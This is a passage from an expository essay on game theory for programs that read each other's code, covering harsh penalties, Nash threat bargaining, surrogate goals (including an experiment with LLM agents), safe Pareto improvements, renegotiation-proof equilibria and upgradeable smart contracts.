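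Economists have studied this trade-off in crime. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, asked how a society should choose the probability of convicting an offender and the size of the punishment. Raising the probability requires spending more on police and courts. If offenders respond only to the average punishment, society can halve the probability, double the punishment and deter just as many people for less money. Repeating this step leads to a tiny probability and an enormous punishment. The economist Serge-Christophe Kolm summarized the result as "hang offenders with probability zero" (quoted in Dhami and al-Nowaihi, 2011, *An extension of the Becker proposition to non-expected utility theory*).

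Programs could save effort in the same way. Suppose CliqueBot is 50 lines long and checks only one random line of its opponent's text. An exact copy always passes. Any other text differs in at least one line, so the check catches it at least 2% of the time. With X as the penalty, a player who changes "cooperate" to "defect" averages at most 0.98 × 5 − 0.02 × 100 = 2.9, which is less than 3. With defection as the penalty, the program would have to check half the lines.

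Becker saw limits to his argument. People who enjoy risk respond more to the probability of conviction than to the size of the punishment, so keeping the probability high works better for them. Judges and juries may also refuse to convict when the punishment is very high. He noted that English law in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries prescribed death for less serious offences, but the courts seldom imposed it. Dhami and al-Nowaihi list further objections from later work, including that offenders may be unable to pay huge fines and that such fines do great damage when a court convicts an innocent person. The danger to the innocent is greater with programs, because no jury can soften a program's punishment clause.

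### Punishing a cooperator by mistake

Suppose that 1% of meetings between two cooperating programs end in the penalty because one of them misreads the other. If the penalty is mutual defection, each player averages 0.99 × 3 + 0.01 × 1 = 2.98. If it is X, each averages 0.99 × 3 − 0.01 × 100 = 1.97. When mistakes trigger X in more than about 1.9% of meetings, players who threaten it average less than 1 and would do better never to cooperate. If each program independently makes a mistake 1% of the time, at least one of them does so in 1.99% of meetings, and the average with X is 0.95.

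An author who has to allow for both kinds of error should choose the mildest penalty that still deters. Let *P* be the payoff that both players get when the penalty runs, *q* the probability that a program detects a defector, and *e* the probability that two cooperators end up with the penalty by mistake. Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when

3 − *e*(3 − *P*) ≥ 5 − *q*(5 − *P*).

The table gives the highest *P* that satisfies this condition when *e* is 1%, and the average payoff of two cooperators who use that penalty.

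| Chance of detecting a defector | Payoff under the mildest sufficient penalty | Average payoff of cooperators |
|---|---|---|
| **50%** | 0.96 | 2.98 |
| **25%** | −3.25 | 2.94 |
| **10%** | −17 | 2.80 |
| **3%** | −94 | 2.03 |

The worse the programs are at detecting defectors, the harsher the penalty has to be to deter defection, and the more damage each mistake does. Harsher penalties therefore help only when programs sometimes misread each other's code, and those misreadings are usually what make harsh penalties harmful.

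The random check of one line in 50 misses most defectors but never punishes an exact copy, so it seems to be an exception, but only when both authors submit exactly the same text. If one copy has a stray space, each program finds the difference in 2% of meetings, and at least one uses X in about 4%. The two authors then average about −1.1, although neither tried to cheat.

### Penalties below the minimax value

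In Tennenholtz's equilibrium, programs compare their source code and hold a deviator to its minimax value. Programs that can also predict what the deviator will do may be able to hold it to a lower payoff.

In matching pennies, each player shows one side of a coin. Row wins 1 from Column if the sides match, and Column wins 1 from Row if they differ. A player who picks a side at random, with equal probability, averages 0 whatever the opponent does, so the minimax value is 0 for both. Suppose Row deviates by submitting a program that always plays Heads. If Column's program can only compare texts, it can do no better than randomise, which gives Row 0. If it can work out that Row's program will play Heads, it plays Tails and holds Row to −1. Similarly, the two guards in the earlier example could catch a runner whose program always uses the left door, so the runner would get 0 instead of 3/4.

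Row can get back to 0 by submitting a program that tosses a coin during the game, as long as Column's program can't see the result. A formula in the source code that produces random-looking numbers is not enough, because Column's program could run the same formula. If private coin tosses are available, no player has to accept an agreement worth less than the minimax value, so the harsher penalty doesn't help anyone enforce such an agreement.

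If the rules exclude private coin tosses, the harsher penalty can matter, but only against programs whose move the punisher can predict. If Row's and Column's programs each try to predict the other, they can't both succeed, because one needs the sides to match and the other needs them to differ.

Predicting the opponent's move does not allow a harsher punishment in the prisoner's dilemma or Chicken. A player who defects in the first game or swerves in the second gets at least 1, even if the opponent predicts it.

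### Threats that decide who gets what

A threat that never runs can still change the terms of an agreement. With X in the game, the minimax value in the prisoner's dilemma falls from 1 to −100, and Tennenholtz's theorem covers many more agreements. In one such agreement, Row always cooperates and Column always defects, which gives Row 0 and Column 5. Row would get −100 by submitting any other text. Every agreement that X adds to the theorem leaves at least one player with less than the 1 they could have guaranteed without X. When reading is perfect, a more severe threat therefore doesn't make mutual cooperation any more secure, but it can sustain exploitation.

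The mathematician John Nash had studied how threats affect the division of gains. Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended his earlier theory of bargaining to situations in which players can make threats. Each player first chooses a threat and is bound to carry it out if the two fail to agree. They then bargain. If the players can pay each other, Nash's solution gives each player what they would get if both threats were carried out, plus half of the total that the two save by agreeing. If *S* is the largest total they can reach, and *t*ᵣ and *t*꜀ are Row's and Column's payoffs when the threats are carried out, then Row gets

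½(*S* + *t*ᵣ − *t*꜀).

In Chicken, the drivers' combined payoff *S* is 6, which they get when both swerve. If both threaten to go straight, each would get 0 without an agreement, so each gets 3 from the bargain. If Column could threaten only to swerve and Row threatened to go straight, Row would get 4 and Column 1 without an agreement. The bargain would then give Row 4.5 and Column 1.5.

In the formula, the split depends on the difference between the two players' losses. A threat like X, which leaves both at −100, divides the 6 equally, just as the threat of a crash does. But suppose that Row has a threat that would leave Row at −2 and Column at −6, and that Column can do nothing about it. Row then gets 5 and Column gets 1. A player therefore gets better terms from a threat that would hurt the other player more, while a threat that would hurt both equally does not help, however severe it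 is.

Nash assumed that players would have to carry out their threats. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, apply similar reasoning to repeated games in which players can sign contracts, and find that enforcing threats is much less of a problem there than in Nash's one-shot setting. Source code that nobody can change would also enforce threats, but it doesn't supply Nash's bargaining stage. Programmers who submit their programs simultaneously have to name the same terms in advance, and if they don't, the threats run.

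### Surrogate goals

If severe threats are tempting to write and sometimes run by mistake or miscalculation, one response is to make them less harmful when they do run. *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, a reading list from the Center on Long-Term Risk, traces one such proposal to unpublished work by Caspar Oesterheld in 2016. Tobias Baumann named it the following year.

A *surrogate goal* is a goal that an agent adopts to draw threats away from what it originally cared about. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann gives the example of Alice, who fears death threats from Bob. She changes her goals so that she also cares strongly about preventing anyone from making a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Bob can now threaten to make the sphere instead of threatening to kill her. Alice may still give in and lose money, but if she refuses and Bob carries out the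 threat, he only makes a harmless sphere. Baumann thinks that people would find it hard to change their goals like this, and that the idea is more realistic for advanced AI systems.

The earlier example of a threat against a target with private information shows the possible benefit of replacing the real penalty with a harmless one. The target lost 1 or 4 by complying and 3 by refusing, so it complied half the time and lost ½ × 1 + ½ × 3 = 2 on average. Suppose the target's program reacts to a harmless penalty exactly as it would to the real one, and the harmless penalty costs the threatener 1, as the real one does. The threatener's average payoff is still 0.5, but the target's author now loses ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5 on average.

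This arrangement gives the target's author a reason to cheat by submitting a program that always refuses when threatened with the harmless penalty. The threatener can remove that reason if the author has to write the program before knowing whether complying will mean a loss of 1 or 4. The threatener's program can then read the target's code, check that it complies when the loss is 1 and refuses when it is 4, and use the real penalty against any other code. An author who tried to cheat would go back to an average loss of 2. But an author who already knew that the loss was 1 could submit a program that falsely reports a loss of 4 and refuses, and would lose nothing. The real penalty discouraged this pretence, because a target that refused lost 3.

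Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tried to give language models surrogate goals. They wrote 101 scenarios in which somebody threatens the model's user. In a typical scenario, a competitor threatens to spend $100 on negative advertisements unless the user leaves a market. In the surrogate version, the competitor threatens to burn $100 instead. A model with the right surrogate goal would give in to both threats equally often.

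Simply telling models to adopt the surrogate goal worked badly. Training them further on examples worked much better. So did using separate prompts to detect a surrogate threat, translate it into the ordinary one, and answer the translation, so that the model never saw the surrogate threat when it decided. The separate prompts also had the fewest side effects. In 1,216 scenarios that involved burning money but no threat, they changed the models' choices by at most 1–5%, compared with about 9% for further training.

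The results come from models such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which are several generations old. GPT-3.5 often refused to translate threats, so only 55 of the 101 scenarios gave a usable result for it. No threatener in the experiment chose between the two threats, so the results show that a model can treat them alike, but not that a threatener would switch.

A threatener has no reason to switch to threatening the surrogate goal if the target treats both threats alike and carrying out either one would be equally bad for the threatener. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest making the target slightly less likely to give in to the original threat. But a threatener who doesn't understand the surrogate goal will then meet more refusals and carry out more real threats.

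Baumann more generally requires that a surrogate goal make threats neither more nor less attractive. If it makes them less attractive, threateners may punish people for adopting it by targeting their original goal. If it makes them more attractive, there will be more threats. In *Surrogate goals and private information*, Baumann (2019) examines one reason this balance is hard to strike, which is that only the threatener may know how much it would lose by carrying out each threat.

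In the example above, the threatener gains 2 if the target complies and loses 1 by carrying out the real penalty. If the target complies only a quarter of the time, the threatener's average payoff is ¼ × 2 − ¾ × 1 = −0.25, so it doesn't make the threat. If it would lose only 0.5 by carrying out the harmless penalty, the average becomes ¼ × 2 − ¾ × 0.5 = 0.125, and the threat is worth making. As long as the target reacts to both penalties alike, a threatener that would lose more by carrying out the harmless one will threaten the real one instead, so the surrogate goal can make threats more common but never less common.

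Baumann raises other difficulties. A threatener might threaten both goals at once. The agent has to distinguish threats from ordinary offers of trade, and the threatener has to believe that the new goal is genuine. Once an agent cares about platinum spheres, it also has a reason to protect them with another surrogate goal, or to delete the goal. Programs that can read each other's source code would avoid the last two problems, because a threatener can check that the goal is there and nobody can delete it after submitting the program. The other problems would remain.

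### Safe Pareto improvements

A *Pareto improvement* is a change that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. In 2022, Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer generalised surrogate goals into *safe Pareto improvements*, which are guaranteed to leave every player at least as well off, however they would otherwise have played. DiGiovanni and colleagues give the example of two sides that would go to war over a territory. The two sides could instead tell their representatives to hold a lottery in which each side's chance of getting the territory equals its chance of winning the war.

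Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, show how this could work in a version of Chicken with a much worse crash. Player 2 has an extra action, Concede, which gives player 1 a payoff of 8 and player 2 a payoff of 0. Player 2 would never concede in ordinary play, because swerving is always better for them than conceding. Before the game, the players bind themselves to a symbolic game in which each secretly writes down "dare" or "swerve". The two words determine what the players will do and what they will pay each other.

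| Words written by players 1 and 2 | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs in the symbolic game |
|---|---|---|
| **dare, dare** | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| **dare, swerve** | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| **swerve, dare** | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| **swerve, swerve** | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

For example, if player 1 writes "dare" and player 2 writes "swerve", player 2 concedes and player 1 pays 3 of the 8 to player 2. If both write "dare", a lottery decides whether they crash or both swerve. An average payoff of −2 means that they crash with probability 5/12.

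Every payoff in the symbolic game is half the original payoff plus 2.5, so the players' incentives do not change. In both games, a player does better by daring if the probability that the other dares is below 1/6. Players who would have clashed still clash, but they lose much less, and they don't have to agree in advance on who should give way. This assumes that people play two games the same way if the payoffs differ only by such a rescaling. Players who see that a crash is now less terrible might dare more often, even though their incentives are the same.

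In many games no such improvement exists. In the Chicken game used in earlier sections, mutual swerving gives each driver 3, and no other outcome has a total as high as 6. Payments can't raise both drivers above 3, so that payoff has to stay at 3. Any rescaling that kept it there and raised the payoff for a crash above 0 would also lower the payoff of 4 for going straight against a driver who swerves, leaving the driver who goes straight worse off. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that if the players can also sell an outsider a contract whose value depends on the words they write, an improvement exists in essentially every game except those in which the payoffs always add up to the same total. The drivers then need a buyer as well as a way to bind themselves.

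## Forgiving, renegotiating and rewriting the code

Safe Pareto improvements make a punishment less harmful when it is carried out. Players could go further and cancel it once they see that it is about to hurt them both. But if they expect to cancel it, it may no longer deter anyone. Economists first studied this problem in repeated games.

### Punishments that both players want to drop

Ray (2006), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, a set of lecture notes, illustrates the problem with a game that two players play twice.

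| | Column plays A | Column plays B | Column plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row plays A** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |
| **Row plays B** | 5, 0 | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **Row plays C** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the players meet only once, both playing B is an equilibrium, and so is both playing C. Both playing A is not, because either player could gain 1 by switching to B. With two rounds, they can plan to play A first, then B if both did so and C otherwise. A player who cheats by playing B in the first round gains 1 in that round and loses 2 in the second, so players who care enough about the second round keep to the plan.

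Now suppose the players can talk between the rounds. After one of them has cheated, both prefer B to C, and B is an equilibrium, so they have good reason to agree on it. The cheater then gets 5 and 3 instead of 4 and 3, so the players can no longer sustain A, the best outcome, in the first round.

In *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, Farrell and Maskin (1989) raise the same objection to grim trigger. The strategy is subgame perfect, but after a defection the injured player gets only 1 per round and might suggest overlooking the offence and returning to cooperation, which gives 3. If both players believe that cooperation can last, it is hard to see why they would give it up forever because one of them cheated once.

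A subgame-perfect equilibrium is *weakly renegotiation-proof* if no two of its continuations, after any histories, are such that both players strictly prefer the same one. Past behaviour can determine which continuation the players follow, but it cannot make them follow one when both would prefer another from the same equilibrium. Grim trigger fails this test because both players prefer the 3 per round they get from cooperating to the 1 per round they get from defecting. Permanent defection passes because it has only one continuation.

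### Making the offender pay

Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma can pass the test if the punishment benefits the injured player. After a defection, the offender cooperates for one round while the other player defects, and then both cooperate again. If the offender defects during the punishment round, the punishment starts again.

With the payoffs used so far, the offender gains 2 by defecting and loses 3 in the next round, so the punishment deters defection when *d*, the probability of another round, is at least 2/3. An offender who refuses the punishment gets 1 instead of 0 but loses 3 a round later, so accepting it is worthwhile when *d* is at least 1/3. The punisher gets 5 instead of 3, so it would turn down any proposal to forget the offence.

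Farrell conjectured in notes from 1983 that only permanent defection would survive renegotiation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (van Damme 1986, published 1989) showed that the conjecture was wrong. If the players are patient enough, every outcome that gives each of them more than the minimax value can be supported by an equilibrium in which the punisher always gains by punishing.

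In a short reply, *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium*, Farrell and Maskin (1989) acknowledged van Damme's result and added that cooperation in the dilemma needs no more patience than it did without the new requirement. Grim trigger works from *d* = 1/2. A one-round punishment needs more patience than that, and a two-round punishment works from about 0.58. Cooperation can still be sustained at exactly *d* = 1/2 if the offender cooperates for two rounds while the punisher defects, then defects once while the punisher cooperates, after which both cooperate. This is worth as much to the offender as permanent defection, and the punisher does better than under mutual cooperation.

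The same idea removes the crashes from repeated Chicken. The earlier punishment, in which both drivers went straight for one round, is not renegotiation-proof because both would rather skip it. Instead, the offender can swerve for a round while the other driver goes straight. The offender gains 1 by going straight when both should swerve, then gets 1 instead of 3 in the punishment round, so one round is enough to deter the offense when *d* is at least 1/2. Swerving is the best reply to a driver who goes straight, so the offender has no reason to resist.

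Under Farrell and Maskin's general theorem, such a punishment needs a pair of actions for each player that leaves that player with less than the agreed payoff, even if the player replies as well as possible, and gives the other player at least the agreed payoff. Sufficiently patient players can then sustain the agreement.

Some games have no such pairs of actions, or have them only for some agreements. When two firms compete on price, Farrell and Maskin find that an agreement that maximises joint profits is weakly renegotiation-proof only if each firm gets at least nearly a third of those profits. In one version of stone-paper-scissors, a winner gets 1, a loser gets 0, and both players get 0 if they tie. The players could average 1/2 each by taking turns to win, but no renegotiation-proof equilibrium gives them more than the 1/3 they get by choosing at random. No punishment favours the punisher,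 because the offender can always get at least as much as the punisher.

Almost three decades later, Günther (2017), in *A Note on "Renegotiation in Repeated Games"*, found an error in the proof of the theorem. Farrell and Maskin had assumed that players who randomise separately could reach certain payoffs, but some of those payoffs require a shared coin. Günther repaired the proof and concluded that the original conditions were still sufficient. The published version, by Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019), uses slightly more demanding conditions. The error concerns only payoffs that no single pair of actions produces, so it does not affect mutual cooperation or mutual swerving.

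### When an offer to forgive is itself an offence

Weak renegotiation-proofness assumes that players will drop a punishment whenever both prefer another continuation. Safronov and Strulovici (2014), in *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, ask what happens if one player must propose the change and the other must accept or refuse it. Suppose a punishment in the prisoner's dilemma is worth 2 per round to each player, and Row proposes a return to mutual cooperation, which is worth 3 to each. If the players' convention is that a refusal leads to play worth 4 to Column and 1.5 to Row, Column refuses. Row can predict this, so it does better to say nothing.

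Safronov and Strulovici compare the proposal to a bribe. Both parties may gain from a bribe, but a person who exposes the offer can earn a reward, and the person who made it can suffer for it. Their condition for an outcome to survive, when players are patient and can make proposals often, rules out nothing above the minimax values in the dilemma or Chicken, but it does rule out some outcomes in other games.

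Players who all want to forgive therefore do not always undo a punishment. Whether they do depends on how they treat anyone who suggests forgiveness, and the same question arises for programs.

### What the owner of a punishing program would like to change

If the owner of a punishing program can still change its code, the owner's later wishes matter, and they differ between the dilemma and Chicken. The table shows the punisher's position when its opponent has submitted DefectBot in the dilemma or StraightBot in Chicken, with the punisher's payoff first.

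| | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken |
|---|---|---|
| **The punishment runs** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Only the punisher changes its action** | 0, 5 | 1, 4 |
| **Both change their actions** | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |

In Chicken, the punisher's owner faces a *unilateral temptation* to swerve, whatever the opponent's owner does. The Prisoner's Dilemma has no such temptation. In both games, though, the two owners face a *joint temptation*, because they could do better by changing their programs together.

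### The last chance to rewrite

Suppose both players submit programs and read each other's code, and only Column can then submit a replacement. The value of this option depends on whether Row's program reads Column's original code or the replacement when it runs.

If Row's program reads the final version, Column is at a disadvantage. In Chicken, Row can submit StraightBot and get 4, the same as a driver who publishes StraightBot first. In the dilemma, Row can submit a program that cooperates with probability 0.34 against the exact text of CooperateBot and defects against everything else. Column then earns 3 × 0.34 = 1.02 by submitting CooperateBot and at most 1 by submitting anything else. Column therefore does best by submitting CooperateBot, and Row earns 0.34 × 3 + 0.66 × 5 = 4.32.

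Row's program might instead act on the code that Column first submitted. If both players submitted CliqueBot, Column can switch to DefectBot after the texts match and get 5. This works only if Row's author did not expect the switch. An author who knows that Column can change its program without consequences will submit DefectBot, and both players get 1. In Chicken, such an author will submit StraightBot, and Column will have to swerve. The following table gives Row's payoff first.

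| | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken |
|---|---|---|
| **Neither player can rewrite** | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| **Row's program reads Column's final code, and Row's author knows that Column can rewrite** | 4.32, 1.02 | 4, 1 |
| **Row's program reads Column's old code, and Row's author knows this** | 1, 1 | 4, 1 |
| **Row's program reads Column's old code, and Row's author does not know this** | 0, 5 | 1, 4 |

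The first row assumes that both players submit the version of CliqueBot for each game. Column gains from a last chance to rewrite its program only in the fourth row, where the rewrite surprises Row. In every other case, Column would do better to give up that chance, provided that Row could see it had done so.

If both players can replace their programs at the same final moment, and the programs read the final versions, the first submissions are not binding. The final round is an ordinary program game, and two CliqueBots are still an equilibrium. But the extra round makes cheating less risky if the players use it to forgive. Suppose Row submits DefectBot first. If Column has submitted CliqueBot, both owners can see that they would get 1 each, so they agree to switch to matching CliqueBots and get 3 each. If Column has submitted CooperateBot and misses its chance to replace it, Row gets 5.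 Submitting DefectBot first therefore never does worse for Row than an honest first submission, and sometimes does better.

### Programs that renegotiate

The owners don't have to rewrite anything if the programs can settle a dispute themselves. DiGiovanni and colleagues, who described the missed meeting in the Scheduling Game, propose a type of program that does this. Each *renegotiation program* has two parts. One is a *default*, which is any ordinary program. The other is a *renegotiation function*, a rule that assigns to each outcome either the same outcome or one that is at least as good for both players. The program runs as follows:

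```
if the opponent's program is also a renegotiation program:
    work out the outcome if both programs used their defaults
    apply both programs' rules to that outcome
    if the two rules give the same result:
        play my part of that result
    otherwise:
        play my part of the original outcome
otherwise:
    play what my default would play against this opponent
```

Two CliqueBots that differ by one space can each serve as the default of a renegotiation program. The program's first line checks that both programs have the right structure, so small differences between the defaults don't matter here. The next line computes that the defaults would both defect. If both renegotiation rules replace mutual defection with mutual cooperation, both programs cooperate. If one rule does this and the other replaces it with something else, the programs fall back on defecting. The last line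 covers opponents that have no rule to compare, such as a plain DefectBot. Against them, the program does what its default would do on its own.

A program's author might worry that making it willing to renegotiate would lead other programs to treat it worse. DiGiovanni and colleagues rule this out by assuming that when two programs won't reach a settlement, each responds to a renegotiation program exactly as it would to that program's default. They think it implausible that players would punish a program for an ability that makes no difference to how it treats them. Under this assumption, adding a renegotiation function to a program never lowers its expected payoff, because the payoff stays the same if the opponent doesn't settle, and any settlement is at least as good as the default outcome.

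The plain CliqueBot violates the assumption because it defects against a copy of itself with a renegotiation function added, whose text is longer. An author who expects to meet CliqueBot would therefore lose at least 2 by adding a renegotiation function. Safronov and Strulovici's result also gives a reason to defect against programs that offer to renegotiate, since players can protect a punishment by punishing anyone who offers to drop it.

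### What renegotiation guarantees

The rules must also select the same settlement, which may be as hard as agreeing on an outcome in the first place. DiGiovanni and colleagues' second type of program avoids part of this problem by naming a set of acceptable settlements instead of one. If the two sets overlap, the programs pick a settlement from the overlap that cannot be improved for one player without making the other worse off. A program can also let its set depend on the opponent's, so that it offers a modest settlement only to opponents that would refuse a better one.

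With these programs, each player can count on getting at least the lowest payoff they would get in any *efficient* outcome. An outcome is efficient if no other outcome is better for one player without being worse for the other. In Chicken, the efficient outcomes range from 4 for one driver and 1 for the other to the reverse, so each driver's minimum is 1. After a predicted crash, Row's program can safely accept any settlement that gives Column exactly 1 and Row at least 1, and Column's program can safely accept any that gives Row exactly 1 and Column at least 1. The only settlement that fits both conditions gives each driver 1. The programs can produce it with a shared lottery that makes both swerve a third of the time and crash otherwise.

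Accepting these extra settlements carries little risk, because they give the opponent no more than its minimum, or its default payoff if that is higher. The opponent therefore has no reason to become more demanding, and the guarantee's second assumption is that it won't. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that they cannot raise the minimum without further assumptions. They leave open which plausible conditions would violate these assumptions.

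In the prisoner's dilemma, the guarantee is worthless because one efficient outcome gives Row 0 and Column 5. Row's guaranteed minimum is therefore 0, less than the 1 Row would get from mutual defection.

### Which settlements still deter

A program that accepts settlements too readily can undermine its own threat to punish defection. Suppose that Column's program has CliqueBot as its default and accepts any settlement that leaves Column no worse off than mutual defection would. Row can submit a program with DefectBot as its default and a rule that replaces mutual defection with a lottery in which Column always cooperates and Row cooperates a third of the time. Column gets ⅓ × 3 = 1, the same as from mutual defection. Row gets ⅓ × 3 + ⅔ × 5 = 4.33, more than the 3 it would have earned with CliqueBot. Row could make the settlement strictly better for Column by cooperating slightly more often.

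DiGiovanni and colleagues' programs do not have to be this compliant. The extra settlements their guarantee requires would leave a defector in the dilemma and a deviator in Chicken with a payoff of 1 each. Both payoffs are below 3, so renegotiating up to the guaranteed minimum does not weaken the deterrent in either game, but accepting everything beyond that minimum could.

The remedy is a limit on the deviator's payoff. If *s* is what the deviator gets from the settlement, deviating is worse than cooperating whenever *s* is below 3. How much below depends on the chance that the deviation succeeds. Suppose that it succeeds with probability *c*, because the opponent turns out to be a CooperateBot or misreads the code, and earns 5. Otherwise the deviator gets *s*. Cooperating is at least as good when

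5*c* + (1 − *c*)*s* ≤ 3, or *s* ≤ (3 − 5*c*) / (1 − *c*).

| Chance that the deviation succeeds | Highest settlement that still deters |
|---|---|
| **0%** | 3 |
| **10%** | 2.78 |
| **25%** | 2.33 |
| **50%** | 1 |

The punisher can't be lenient at all when half of all deviations succeed, but most of the harm of mutual defection is unnecessary when few do.

The limit applies only to the deviator, so the punisher can get a high payoff from a settlement. If the deviator always cooperates and the punisher defects with probability one third, the deviator gets 2 and the punisher gets 3.67. Both prefer this to 1, and neither can get more without the other getting less. This carries out in a single round the punishment from the repeated dilemma, in which the offender cooperates while the punisher defects.

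A settlement that rewards the punisher can fail when neither player has clearly offended. Two versions of CliqueBot that differ by a single space would each treat the other as the deviator. If each then demanded to be the one that defects a third of the time, their rules would give different results and both players would get 1. A settlement that slightly lowers both players' payoffs avoids this dispute. For example, a shared lottery that makes both cooperate 90% of the time and both defect otherwise gives each player 2.8.

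### Disagreements about what is fair

People who write programs can also disagree about what the agreement should have been. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, considers two players who know each other's source code and play four rounds of a prisoner's dilemma that pays 2 each for mutual defection instead of the usual 1. Defecting throughout gives each player 8, and cooperating throughout gives each 12. The first player regards 12 each as fair, but the second offers to cooperate in only three rounds if the first cooperates in all four, which would give the first player 9 and the second 14. Yudkowsky thinks the first player should refuse, even though 9 is better than 8, because anyone who could read the code of a player who accepted would never offer more.

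He proposes accepting an unfair bargain only if the other side also does worse than it would under the fair one. Suppose the second player sincerely thinks that 11 and 13 is the fair division. The first player can accept 10 and 11. The second player then gets 11 instead of the 12 it would get by agreeing to the first player's division, so it gains nothing by claiming a different idea of fairness. The first player also gets less than the second player considers fair, 10 instead of 11. Both still do better than by defecting throughout.

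Yudkowsky's rule replaces the 3 in the limit on settlements with "the fair payoff." It is stricter in that it also limits what the deviator can accept. A program that considers 3 each to be fair and follows his rule would not accept 2 for itself and 3.67 for the punisher. Two such programs can therefore settle only on outcomes that give each of them 3 or that leave both below 3, such as 2.8 each. Yudkowsky does not say how to find the fair outcome. He adds that the losses have to account for the other side's alternatives, since a worse deal is no penalty if the other side can get the same deal elsewhere.

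Stuart, a commenter on the post, suggested giving each player what the other considers that player's fair share. Here that would be 11 and 12, which is better for both than 10 and 11. But the second player then gets 12 whether it accepts the first player's division or insists on its own. Another commenter objected that someone with nothing to lose by making an unfair demand may well make it, and that even a tiny penalty would prevent this. For the same reason, the limit in the dilemma should be slightly below 3. *Cooperative Oracles*, a later post on the same theme, formalises the proposal by giving each player a set of outcomes in which it does not feel exploited.

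A limit on settlements is as hard to keep as any other threat. Suppose Row can no longer change its program, which offers Column 1.05 and otherwise defects. If Column's limit makes its program refuse, Column gets 1, so Column's owner would rather delete the limit and accept. This gives Column a unilateral temptation that the dilemma lacked before. The limit deters Row only if Column's owner can't remove it.

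### Code that can change in practice

DiGiovanni and colleagues mention two ways that conditional commitments like these could work. Countries negotiating over the climate might pass laws whose terms depend on other countries' laws, although a legislature can usually repeal its own laws. Parties could also use a *smart contract*, a program that can hold and transfer money. It is stored on a blockchain, a record that many computers maintain together, and those computers run it as written.

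On Ethereum, a blockchain for smart contracts, a contract can check another contract's *code hash*, a short fingerprint of its code. In practice, different programs have different hashes. A contract can also look up its own hash, so a CliqueBot written as a contract does not need Howard's trick of storing its instructions twice. It compares the two hashes and cooperates if they match. If the check and the resulting payments happen within one transaction, nobody can replace any code in between.

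The hash covers a contract's code but not its stored data, which matters because many contracts are *upgradeable*. Such a contract usually consists of a short program, called a *proxy*, that passes every request to a second program, whose address is in the proxy's stored data. Whoever controls the proxy can change this address, which changes the contract's behavior but not its visible code or hash.

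Suppose Row and Column use identical proxies, but Row's points to CliqueBot and Column's points to DefectBot. CliqueBot compares the hashes of the two proxies, finds that they match and cooperates, so Row gets 0 and Column gets 5. To avoid this, CliqueBot must also follow the pointer and compare the hashes of the programs behind the proxies. One contract cannot read another's stored data directly, so Column's proxy must have a function that returns the address of the program it points to. CliqueBot can rely on that address if it has already checked that the function in the proxy's code returns it correctly.

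Somebody who wants to know whether a threat in a smart contract will hold therefore has to inspect more than the clause that contains it:

- the code that finally decides the action, after following every pointer
- who can change a pointer, and whether a change could take effect before the program acts
- the stored settings that the code reads, such as a switch that turns off the punishment or the highest settlement that the program will accept
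- whether the owner can avoid the punishment's cost in some other way, for example by emptying the account from which the contract pays.

A pointer is harmless if nobody can change it. Some upgradeable contracts impose a waiting period before a change takes effect, and a threat in such a contract is reliable during that period.

Another arrangement allows a change only if several people approve it. If both players in Chicken had to approve any change to either program, a punisher could not switch to swerving after reading StraightBot without the other player's approval. The two owners could still agree to avoid a crash, but the terms might be bad for the punisher. StraightBot's owner could offer to approve only a change that makes the punisher swerve. The punisher's owner would get 1 by approving it and 0 by refusing, and the deviator would get 4. To keep the deviator below 3, the contract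 needs a limit on settlements that the two owners cannot remove even together.
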